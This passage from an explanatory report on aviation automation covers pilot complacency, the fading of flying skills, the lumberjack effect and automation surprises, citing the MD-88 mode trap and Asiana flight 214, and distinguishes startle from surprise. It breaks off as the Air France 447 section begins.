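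Complacency is harder to prove than these results might suggest. Neville Moray, another psychologist of automation, pointed out that even an ideal monitor will miss some failures, because nobody can look at everything at once. A missed failure shows complacency only if the person was checking less often than the automation's record justified. To judge that, researchers need a standard for how often is enough, and many experiments don't have one. If a fuel computer is wrong once in ten thousand flights, pilots may be right to check it only rarely.

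### Which flying skills fade

Researchers can test the loss of practice more directly than any other part of Bainbridge's argument. Fields other than aviation have this problem too. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real.

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, stopped their flying for four months and tested them again. People could still scan the instruments and move the controls well if they had learned these skills thoroughly, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of position and recognising abnormal situations.

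Airline pilots keep flying, but Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether years of using automation have a similar effect. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. A colleague in the other seat carried out routine requests but gave no help with problems.

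The hand-flying was mostly sound. On the arrival, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from 8 percent of their assigned speeds with the autopilot on, and from 15 percent when they flew by hand without the flight director, the display that shows a pilot which way to steer. The difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying by hand without the flight director. Oddly, speed control was worst with partial automation. During the missed approach, when the pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away, pilots who flew by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on strayed from 38 percent of their assigned speeds, compared with 6 percent with both off.

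Mental skills held up much less well. The researchers had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot made none of these errors. The typical mistake was failing to look at the chart, work out the aircraft's position and decide what came next, all jobs the computer normally does.

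Then came something close to Bainbridge's question about the failed alarm. The researchers secretly disabled the alerts for instrument failures and introduced three faults.

| Hidden fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who cross-checked | Pilots who diagnosed it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
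| Heading indicator wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. In the airspeed failure, no correct airspeed reading was available, so a first stall warning was perhaps forgivable. Half the pilots had two or fewer stall warnings, but the other half had between four and 13. At the first warning, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

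This supports Bainbridge more on mental skills than on manual ones, although the experiment can't show decay directly because nobody had tested these pilots 20 years earlier. The study also had no comparison group from less automated aircraft, and it relied on the pilots' own recollection that they had once been well trained. The error rates should be higher than a real crew's, because each pilot's colleague had been told not to speak up.

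The reassuring result about hand-flying may not last either. All 16 pilots said they had practised a lot without an autopilot or flight director in their early training. In 1983 Bainbridge noted a concern that automated systems were relying on the skills of operators who had once controlled by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Casner and colleagues similarly warn that their findings may no longer apply if airlines train new pilots with less hand-flying.

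### Wandering thoughts

Automation is supposed to free pilots to think ahead. Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler tested this in a separate 2014 study by interrupting airline pilots in a simulator and asking what they were thinking about. With more automation, the pilots did think ahead more, but when everything was going to plan, more of their thoughts drifted away from the flight.

The skills experiment used the same method. About every two minutes, the researchers asked pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something unrelated. Unrelated thoughts made up 20 percent of answers with the autopilot on, about 12 percent when pilots flew by hand with the flight director and about 7 percent when they flew by hand without it.

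Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and got more stall warnings after the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually think about something else while the automation works lose the skill of following the flight. The results are consistent with that explanation, but both correlations come from only 16 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. Cause and effect could also be reversed, if pilots who find navigation difficult have stopped trying to follow it.

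Gouraud and colleagues (2017) link mind wandering to complacency. In their account, an operator comes to overestimate a highly reliable system's competence and puts less effort into monitoring it. The operator's mind then has room to drift, often without the operator noticing.

### Can a person have too little to do?

Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002 that a person's attention capacity shrinks when the work demands little of it. If so, an idle pilot has less attention to give to a sudden failure than a busier pilot would, even though the idle pilot seems to have more to spare.

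They tested the idea in a driving simulator. Drivers did a small visual task whenever they had attention to spare, while automation took over some or all of the driving. The researchers compared correct answers with the time spent looking at the extra task:

*attention ratio = correct answers ÷ seconds spent looking at the extra task*

Young and Stanton found that drivers gave fewer correct answers per second of looking as the driving got easier, and inferred that their capacity had shrunk. If capacity were fixed, drivers should work at the same rate and have longer to do it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a driver gets 20 answers right in 40 seconds of looking, a ratio of 0.5. With the automation on, the same driver looks for 90 seconds and gets 30 right, a ratio of 0.33.

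A simpler explanation is that people don't hurry when they have time to spare. The ratio would fall in the same way, but the driver might work faster immediately in an emergency. An experiment would have to measure how well people perform in the first moments after demand jumps to distinguish between the two explanations.

Research on vigilance offers a different account, in which watching for rare events is hard work that drains capacity over time. Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, applied this resource theory to people supervising several simulated drones. A pilot three hours into a quiet cruise should benefit from a rest if watching has drained capacity, but needs something to do if capacity has shrunk for lack of demand.

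Supervising automation may not always produce low workload. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on drivers as mixed, with some studies reporting too little workload and others about the same as in manual driving. Results from cars are a weak guide to pilots' workload, though, because a pilot in cruise has a different job from a driver in traffic.

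### Does more automation make a failure worse?

If Bainbridge is right, people should cope worse with a failure the more the automation had been doing for them. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and advice from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. Participants had different amounts of control. When the expert system failed, those with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from working out the answer to passively receiving it.

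In a follow-up study, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested 30 people on a different task at several levels of automation and got different results. Situation awareness tended to be higher with more automation, and performance after a failure varied little with the level of automation.

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tried to settle the matter in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. The studies measured such different things that the researchers could not average the results directly. Within each study they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them again by performance, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. The statistic is Kendall's tau:

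*tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs*

Three conditions make three pairs. If performance rises with automation in two pairs and falls in one, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. Tau is +1 if performance improves with every step up in automation and −1 if it worsens with every step.

While the automation worked, the average correlation (tau) between degree of automation and performance was +0.51, so more automation generally meant better results. After it failed and people had to do the task by hand, tau was −0.34, so more automation generally meant worse ones. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29), and so did reported workload (−0.24), though the workload trend was less clear.

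The pattern looked much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. Tau was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues therefore advised keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever they may have to take over. But the −0.90 is too thin a basis for a design rule, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure, and the same three researchers, including Onnasch, ran both.

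*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) gives the advice some indirect support. In its experiment, a computer helped pilots with targeting while they tracked and monitored by hand. The pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they made the final decision to release the weapon than when the computer made that decision too. The computer never failed, though, so the study doesn't test how well pilots take over.

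Tau also shows only how consistent an effect is, not how large, so delays of half a second and half a minute can produce the same value.

### The objection from the control room

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) therefore tested the lumberjack effect on experienced operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. The operators did realistic work with different degrees of automation, and the predicted trade-off did not appear.

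Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts go beyond one experiment. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. If that's right, researchers can't predict what will happen in a control room from laboratory tasks, however many they run, and should start by studying the real work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020; "DOA" is degree of automation) that the experiment had not properly tested their claim. They objected to the kind of automation it used, and said it lacked a proper measure of routine performance and measured situation awareness badly. They added that it might have had too few participants to detect an effect, and they read the operators' ratings as partly supporting the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder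 They Fall?* (2020) and kept their conclusion.

The point about sample size is serious because expert operators are scarce, so experiments with them are small and can easily miss a real effect. But the small samples also mean that nobody has convincingly shown the effect in experts. The lumberjack effect seems reasonably well supported for novices on laboratory tasks but unproven for professionals.

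A cockpit also differs from both settings. Like the plant operators, pilots are experts with alarms, procedures and colleagues to help them, but they can't shut the process down, and some failures give them only seconds to respond. The trade-off might matter more in a cockpit than in a control room, but that is a guess until someone runs the experiment with airline crews.

### What Bainbridge proposed

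Bainbridge proposed safeguards for automated plants but did not conclude that engineers should automate less. Where a failure allows only a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If nobody could build such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Where there is slightly more time, heavily practised manual responses can give the operator time to think. To maintain skills in general, she suggested that operators do some hands-on control in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible.

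Airlines partly do this. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the 747 study at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, though nearly all of them left the flight director on. None practised navigating by radio beacons alone. Seven had at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument failures in their airline's training, but they handled the hidden faults no better than the others did. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had already argued that training should teach general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

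All of this costs money, which is hardest to justify for equipment that rarely fails. Bainbridge wrote that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

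## Automation surprise: when the aircraft does something the crew did not expect

In the 747 skills experiment, the researchers gave pilots faulty instruments, but automation can confuse a crew just as much when every part of it is working.

Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings defined automation surprise in a 1997 handbook chapter. Woods and Sarter restate the idea in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), where the automatic flight system surprises the crew by doing something or failing to do something. They also list questions that pilots ask when this happens, such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

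### Malfunctions, mode errors and startle

A malfunction can cause an automation surprise, but many surprises happen while the equipment is working as its designers intended. Woods and Sarter found that designers often responded to evidence of such problems by saying that the system had "performed as designed". That may be true, but it is a weak defence because the crew still didn't know what the aircraft was about to do.

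A mode error is an action that would suit one mode but is wrong in the active one. On early Airbus A320s, for example, pilots set the descent angle and the descent rate in the same window. A pilot who dialled in 33 for an angle of 3.3 degrees would descend at about 800 feet per minute at approach speed. If the panel was in descent-rate mode, 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute. Woods and Sarter point out that a mode error takes both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which one input can have two meanings. Mode errors often lead to surprises, but a crew can also be surprised without making an error, because the automation can change mode by itself.

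Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, whereas surprise is a mismatch between new information and what a person expected. Landman (2017) notes that either can occur without the other. A slow drift away from the planned altitude may surprise a pilot without startling them. Both startle and surprise may have affected the crew of Air France flight 447.

### How the mismatch develops

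An automation surprise usually begins well before the crew notice it. First, the automation changes mode without a direct command, for instance because the aircraft has reached an altitude or because a pilot has pressed a button with a side effect. The flight mode annunciator shows the change in a few letters, which the crew may not read. The pilots expect something else, based on their mental model, or working idea, of how the automation behaves. The aircraft often flies much the same way for a while in either mode, so the crew notice the mismatch only when it flies through an altitude or fails to start its descent.

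Woods and Sarter found that crews mostly discovered the problem from the aircraft's behaviour and seldom from the displays, which leaves less time to recover. They concluded that surprises are most likely when automation acts without having just been instructed to, users have gaps in their mental models, and feedback about what it is doing is weak.

A pilot's mental model can lack just one property of one mode. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a Boeing 757 captain's 2007 report about an approach. The first officer had set 6,100 feet in the panel window and selected "flight level change" to descend. The captain noted that this mode did not protect the altitude restrictions along the approach. A pilot used to a mode that complies with them could easily expect the aircraft to level off when it will not.

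### The MD-88 that climbed past its altitude

Everett Palmer of NASA described a case from a study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour flights in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Rushby (2002) retells the case in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* and turns it into a small mathematical model.

The crew had broken off a landing and levelled at 2,100 feet when a controller cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed that altitude as the limit of the climb. He selected vertical speed mode at about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the button for airspeed mode, in which the autopilot climbs at whatever rate keeps the speed constant. Three seconds later, the autopilot automatically entered altitude capture mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. A tenth of a second after that,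 the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute.

The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at the same rate. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded.

His diagnosis was wrong, because the limit had armed. But when the autopilot entered altitude capture mode, it disarmed the limit because that mode was meant to level the aircraft off. Turning the wheel then returned the autopilot to vertical speed mode with the limit still disarmed.

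A state machine is a list of the conditions a system can be in and the rules for moving between them. Rushby's model of the autopilot includes the pitch mode and whether the limit is armed, while his model of the pilot includes only whether the climb has a limit. The main rules are as follows.

| Event | State machine 1: the autopilot | State machine 2: the pilot's mental model |
| --- | --- | --- |
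| Pilot arms the limit | Limit becomes armed | Climb now has a limit |
| Pilot selects vertical speed or airspeed | Pitch mode changes to the one selected, and the limit stays as it was | No change to the limit |
| Aircraft gets near the target with the limit armed | Pitch mode changes to altitude capture, and the limit disarms | No change |
| Aircraft reaches the target | Altitude capture changes to altitude hold | Aircraft has levelled off, and the limit has done its job |

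The pilot's version is simpler, which is usually a virtue. A pilot doesn't need to know about altitude capture mode as long as the two machines agree on whether the aircraft will level off. They agree when this condition holds:

*pilot expects a limit = limit is armed, or pitch mode is altitude capture*

Running both machines through the captain's actions shows where the condition fails.

| Step | Pitch mode | Limit armed? | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the captain expect it to? |
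| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sets 5,000 feet and selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Presses the airspeed button | Airspeed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autopilot starts to level off | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Turns the vertical speed wheel | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

The machines diverge at the last step. Changing the climb rate had been harmless a moment earlier, and the captain probably could not have read the new mode and stopped his hand in a tenth of a second. He then had about 15 seconds before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet, but the only sign that the limit was gone was a blank space on the annunciator where the letters "ALT" had been.

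Rushby gave the rules to a program that tries every possible sequence of events, and it found this one in 0.24 seconds. He then tried a repair that Nancy Leveson and Palmer had suggested, which keeps the limit armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. That removed the original mismatch but created another, because pressing altitude hold during the climb now cancelled the limit when the pilot would expect it to remain armed. After he undid that part of the change, the program found a third mismatch. A pilot who pressed the arming button again during altitude capture would expect to have cancelled the limit, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby made the button do nothing during altitude capture, and the program then found no mismatches in any of the seven reachable states.

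He also tested a forgetful pilot, who sometimes misremembers whether the limit is armed. Adding a light that showed the true state prevented any mismatch after the pilot's actions, but this assumed the pilot checked the light before every action, which real pilots won't always do.

Rushby wrote that he had no idea whether his rules matched the real MD-88 autopilot, and the mental model is only a plausible guess at what a pilot might believe. The search can find a trap in the logic as written, but it cannot show how often crews will fall into it. Even so, fixing a system with a handful of states took three attempts, which suggests that finding every such trap in a real airliner by inspection would be hard.

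### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777 with 307 people aboard, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in good visibility. Three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and describes the sequence of events in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*.

Five miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above its intended descent path. The pilot flying, a captain in training on the 777, selected flight level change mode to descend faster. But that mode flies towards the altitude set in the panel window, which was higher than the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

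That stopped the climb but helped cause the accident. In flight level change mode, the autopilot, not the autothrottle, controls the speed. If a pilot overrides the autothrottle in this mode by pulling the levers to idle, it switches to a mode called HOLD and leaves the levers where they are. Because the autopilot was also off, no automatic system was controlling the speed. In its ordinary speed mode, the autothrottle would have pushed the levers forward again when the aircraft slowed to its target speed.

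Jacobsen reported in *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing* that the pilot flying told investigators he thought the autothrottle was "always working". None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the autothrottle change to HOLD. The NTSB's briefing slides, *Operational Factors*, add that the pilot flying selected flight level change without announcing it, just before his colleague selected the next flap setting.

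At 500 feet the engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when it needed only about 700. Its speed was falling and had just reached the correct 137 knots, so a quick look at that number alone would have been reassuring. Asiana's procedures required the crew to break off the landing at that point. They became aware of the low speed at about 200 feet and tried to climb away below 100 feet, when the aircraft was no longer able to.

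Asiana crews had an informal practice of switching off both flight directors and then switching the monitoring pilot's back on. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the two switches were never off at the same moment on the accident flight. If they had been, the autothrottle would have gone into speed mode and held 137 knots. The 777 could also add thrust automatically at low speed with the autothrottle off, but this protection did not work in HOLD. Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* quotes NTSB investigator Roger Cox as saying that if it had, thrust would probably have increased 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the accident.

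The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the crew's actions, citing their handling of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of the speed and the late decision to climb away. It found that the complexity of the automation, which was inadequately described in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, also contributed, as did fatigue and weak supervision. Asiana accepted that the crew did not monitor the speed but argued that they had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain it. KQED reported that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem.

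The NTSB's members did not fully agree on how far the remedies should go, according to *'The human must be the boss'* (2014) from AOPA, an association of private pilots. The board recommended a certification review of the 777's automation. It also asked the FAA to require Boeing to explain and demonstrate in its training manual when the autothrottle gives no low-speed protection (NTSB, 2014).

Woods and Sarter used the term "going sour" for accidents in which a minor event leads to a situation the crew could recover from, but a series of small misunderstandings makes it worse. Someone who knows the outcome can easily see the missed chances to recover. Addressing just one of them, with a new callout or a bulletin to pilots, may help a little but leaves the complexity in place.

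### How common surprises are

Accidents are a poor guide to how often automation surprises happen, since almost all surprises end harmlessly. Woods and Sarter found direct evidence of such surprises when they watched crews in full simulated flights. The same problems occurred occasionally in airline service, usually without significant consequences, though a few contributed to accidents. Simulator studies are also unlikely to give a realistic rate, because researchers often build the flights around situations they expect to cause trouble.

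In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each pilot experiences about three automation surprises a year in routine flying. Fewer than 10 percent of the surprises they reviewed put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or altitude. They estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report every one to three years.

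*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017), a further analysis of the same survey, reports that the median pilot flew 28 flights a month. At three surprises a year, that is roughly one for every 110 flights. Only one of the 180 surprises that pilots described damaged the aircraft. Some were very slight. One pilot explained that if the crew reprogram an approach they have already started, the aircraft may turn back towards the beginning of it. The pilot knew why this happened but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

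These figures depend on what volunteers remembered. Pilots probably forget many small surprises, while pilots with a good story may be more likely to respond. The survey also leaves out mismatches that nobody noticed, such as a wrong mode that made no difference. Still, it suggests that a crew will meet surprises regularly over a career and can deal with nearly all of them.

### Inattention, confusing design or ordinary sense-making

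De Boer and Dekker used the survey to compare two explanations. One comes from Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of complacency. In this account, pilots are surprised because they trust the automation too much, monitor it less closely and lose awareness of what it is doing.

In the alternative model, which Rankin, Woltjer and Field published in 2016, people make sense of a situation by fitting what they see into their current understanding of it. They can explain away small discrepancies, and they question that understanding only when a discrepancy is too large to fit. Attentive people normally think this way, so the same thing could happen with any complicated system. De Boer and Dekker also associate complex design with this model, because complexity makes a wrong understanding easier to form.

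They derived three predictions from each model.

| Question | Complacency model | Sense-making model | Pilots' answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the surprise reduce trust in the automation? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change |
| Who or what revealed it? | An alert or the other pilot | The pilot's own realisation | 89% noticed it themselves |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, or lost awareness | Poor knowledge of the system | 63% named a system malfunction |

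De Boer and Dekker concluded that the sense-making model fitted better than the complacency model on all three points, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Under the complacency model, a contradiction only *may* reduce trust, so unchanged trust doesn't refute it. People also tend to remember having solved a problem themselves, and complacent pilots would have difficulty reporting their own complacency.

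The answers about cause are especially hard to interpret. De Boer and Dekker counted "system malfunction" in favour of their model by reinterpreting it as poor understanding, arguing that certified equipment rarely fails. That may often be right, but the pilots did not say it. The paper also seems to mix percentages of causes with percentages of surprises. It gives excessive trust as 12 percent, which is 38 of the 315 causes that pilots listed. The 63 percent for malfunction must be a share of the 180 surprises, and on that basis excessive trust comes to 21 percent. If the 19 percent given for lack of system knowledge is also a share of surprises, pilots blamed excessive trust slightly more often. When asked about surprises in general, though, they rated lack of knowledge as the more frequent cause, by 3.1 to 2.9 on a six-point scale.

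The survey doesn't rule out complacency. It offers better evidence on whether design matters or any system would produce the same surprises. De Boer and Hurts found that surprises were more common with more complex flight control modes, which would be odd if ordinary sense-making were the only cause. Surprises were also more common among less experienced pilots and on duty periods of more than eight hours, so the pilot's condition seems to matter too. These are correlations, but the MD-88 case also suggests that design matters. The captain was actively managing the climb when he fell into the trap, and a change to the logic would have removed that trap.

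If complacency is the main cause, the remedy is to improve pilots' monitoring through training and perhaps alerts. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US government and industry group that de Boer and Dekker quote, observed that training had not fully mitigated errors with flight management systems. Woods and Sarter found that training managers had too little time. Some taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest while flying passengers.

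If design is the main cause, manufacturers should remove modes and simplify the automatic changes between them. Woods and Sarter doubted that it would help much to tell pilots to watch the annunciator more closely or to make small improvements to it. They wanted displays that draw attention to changes and show what the automation will do next. The moving map already does this for the route, and they thought vertical modes probably needed a similar picture of the climb or descent ahead. On the MD-88, such a picture could have shown the planned path passing straight through 5,000 feet.

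According to the sense-making view, some surprises will remain however good the design is. Rankin and colleagues therefore wanted crews to practise with ambiguous and conflicting information, so that they get used to questioning their first explanation. These remedies are compatible, but a manufacturer that blames complacency has little reason to change the aircraft. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) still described the two models as fundamentally divergent.

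### Surprises from learned systems

Rushby could search for traps because conventional autopilots consist largely of explicit rules. According to *Pilot autopilot interaction*, logical statements make up more than 80 percent of the code in modern automatic flight control systems. A system that learned its behaviour from examples may have no list of modes and transitions to put in the first column of the table. Engineers can still test it, but they can't try every case the way Rushby did with his seven states, because inputs such as speed, wind and distance are continuous.

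The Dutch survey covered conventional airliners, so any conclusions about learned systems are inference. Woods and Sarter's three conditions would still apply, and gaps in the pilot's mental model could be harder to close. After the MD-88 flight, an instructor could have told the captain which rule had led to the surprise, and he could have avoided the same surprise from then on. A learned system might behave differently after a small change in the situation, for reasons nobody could state as a rule.

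A learned system could also be less surprising in ordinary use. Developers might train one to level off at the assigned altitude whatever order the pilot pressed the buttons in, which is all the captain wanted. They could also restrict it to a small set of fixed modes and check those exhaustively. The Merlin Labs system avoids the first of the three conditions because it waits for the pilot to say "authorize" before it turns the aircraft. The pilot still has to know what the aircraft will do after that. A display of the intended path would help, even if nobody could explain how the system chose it.

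## Startle and surprise: two different reactions

The MD-88 captain who said "Oops, it didn't arm" as his aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet was surprised, but nothing in the account suggests that he was startled. Pilots and investigators often use the two words interchangeably, but the reactions have different causes and probably need different remedies.

*Startle and Surprise Effect Management* (Masson, 2026) reproduces the definitions of startle and surprise from EASA's guidance on pilot licensing. Startle is the first short, involuntary physical and mental reaction to an unexpected event, and it begins the normal stress response. Surprise is the "emotionally based recognition" that what happened differs from what the person expected.

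Rivera, Talone and colleagues (2014), in *Startle and Surprise on the Flight Deck*, define startle by its cause, a sudden and intense stimulus such as a bang or a flash, which triggers an involuntary reflex along with an emotional and behavioural response. They define surprise much as EASA does, as a cognitive and emotional response to a mismatch with expectation. Surprise can also occur when an expected event does not happen, such as when a pilot checks the collision avoidance display for a nearby aircraft and finds no traffic.

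The definitions differ on whether startle requires an unexpected event. In a 1985 experiment, Paul Ekman and colleagues told people exactly when a blank pistol would fire. The shot no longer surprised them, but they still flinched, though less strongly. Landman (2019), in *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*, concludes from such work that an event need not be unexpected to startle someone, but that it startles more strongly when it is. If so, EASA's wording is slightly too narrow, because it would exclude a flinch at an expected shot.

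### From reflex to stress

In December 2013 a goose shattered the windscreen of a small Cessna just after take-off from an airfield in Illinois. The two pilots reflexively tried to protect themselves, kept control of the aircraft and landed unhurt. Rivera and colleagues use the case as an example of startle.

The muscles react first. Diarra and colleagues put the earliest movement, in the face, at about 14 milliseconds after the stimulus, and the reflex always begins within 100 milliseconds. The eyes shut, the head ducks and the shoulders rise. A mild reflex lasts about 0.3 seconds and a strong one between 1 and 1.5 seconds. The front of the brain takes around 500 milliseconds to process the stimulus, so a pilot flinches before working out what the noise was.

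Meanwhile the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that processes emotion, quickly and roughly assesses the threat. If the slower assessment shows no danger, the reaction fades. If the threat still seems real, a longer stress response develops. The amygdala signals the hypothalamus, which activates the part of the nervous system that prepares the body to fight or flee. The body releases adrenaline and noradrenaline, and later cortisol. The heart and breathing speed up, the pupils widen and sugar enters the blood.

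According to Landman, stress is also thought to weaken the attention that serves a person's goals and strengthen attention to whatever stands out. A stressed pilot would find it harder to work out why two airspeed readings disagree, and would be more easily distracted by a chime that doesn't matter.

The strength of the reflex depends partly on the person's state beforehand. Fear increases it, which is why a sudden noise in a horror film startles people more after a tense build-up. Rivera and colleagues report that the reflex is also stronger in people who are drowsy or resting. A pilot three hours into a quiet night flight and a pilot flying between thunderstorms may therefore both flinch harder than usual.

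Surprise, unlike startle, lasts until the person has made sense of the event, which tends to take longer the further the event is from what they expected.

### Four combinations

Because the reactions have different causes, a cockpit event can produce both, either or neither.

| | Startle | No startle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Surprise** | The autopilot disconnects in calm cruise with a loud alarm | A display quietly goes blank |
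| **No surprise** | Lightning strikes the aircraft in a storm that the crew knew about from the forecast | A pilot switches off the autopilot to land by hand |

These reactions are likely but not certain. A pilot who has just been reading about display failures might take the blank screen calmly, while one who dreads them might not.

The table helps to test whether automation surprises produce startle. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, write that an automation surprise can potentially bring on a "startle factor" that impairs performance. They are right to say "potentially", because startle depends on how the crew find out. A silent mode change provides no sudden or intense stimulus. None of the crew of Asiana flight 214 noticed when the autothrottle changed to HOLD, so the change neither startled nor surprised them. Most pilots in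 the Dutch survey of automation surprises had noticed the problem without an alert, so most of those surprises probably involved no startle.

An autopilot that disconnects by itself is a more likely cause of startle. The alarm is sudden and loud, and a pilot must take over immediately. The Honourable Company of Air Pilots' *The Risk of Startle Reflex* (2021), a safety briefing from a professional body, lists such disconnections among the typical triggers.

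A reaction can also fall between startle and surprise. A pilot on a night approach might glance at the altimeter and realise that the aircraft is a thousand feet too low. Even without a loud noise, this can be frightening, and the pilot's heart may race. Landman considers it debatable whether this is true startle or just a rapid increase in stress.

### Frames and reframing

In a 2017 paper, Landman and colleagues proposed a model of how the two reactions affect a pilot's performance. Its central idea is the frame, a structure in long-term memory that holds knowledge about a kind of situation, including how it normally develops, what to expect next and which actions are appropriate. Rankin and colleagues' sense-making account of automation surprise is similar, and the Landman model combines this kind of explanation with the body's response to threat.

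The model works roughly like this:

1. The active frame guides what the pilot looks at, how they interpret it and what they do.
2. When something happens, a fast appraisal checks whether it is intense or threatening. If it is, the pilot is startled and stress rises.
3. A slower appraisal compares the event with the frame. If they don't match, the pilot is surprised.
4. The pilot then has to reframe, by adjusting the active frame or replacing it with another one from memory.
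5. The new frame guides perception and action, and the cycle continues.

The MD-88 captain went through most of these steps in a few seconds. When the aircraft flew past 5,000 feet, his frame changed from a climb with a limit to a climb whose limit had never armed. The new frame was wrong, but a new frame only has to lead to a suitable action, and this one led him to press altitude hold.

Stress interferes mainly with step 4 because it occupies the working memory and diverts the deliberate attention needed to compare explanations. A pilot who cannot explain a threatening event also remains under threat, which keeps stress high and makes an explanation harder to find.

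Landman describes this effect of stress as hypothetical. She also attributes the confusion that follows an unexpected event to the mismatched frame, and not necessarily to overwhelming stress. Fatigue, poor knowledge of the system or a badly designed display can also prevent reframing, so even a calm pilot can fail to reframe. Her project began in 2015 under the title "Inducing startle response in flight crew", on the assumption that startle was the main problem, but ended up concentrating on surprise.

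*Quantifying Startle and Surprise* (Chen, 2025), a thesis from the same university in Delft, compares the model with two alternatives. In the perceptual cycle model, a person's knowledge directs what they look for, and what they find changes their knowledge. The three-level model describes situation awareness as perceiving, understanding and anticipating.

One of Chen's two cases shows how startle and surprise differ. In December 2014 lightning struck Loganair flight 6780, a Saab 2000 approaching Sumburgh in Scotland. The captain pulled back on the controls without realising that the autopilot was still on, and the autopilot trimmed the nose down against him. The aircraft dived towards the sea before the crew recovered.

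The three-level model identifies the problem as the captain's lack of awareness that the autopilot was engaged, but it explains less about why he continued to miss this. In the perceptual cycle model, his belief that he was flying by hand would have directed his attention to the controls and away from the autopilot's status. In the Landman model, which also contains a perceptual cycle, startle and stress from the lightning may have made that belief harder to abandon. This makes the Landman model the most useful of the three for this subject, but it also has more links that need evidence, and a model with frames, startle and stress can explain almost any error after the event.

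### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The sequence below, with times in UTC, comes from the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator.

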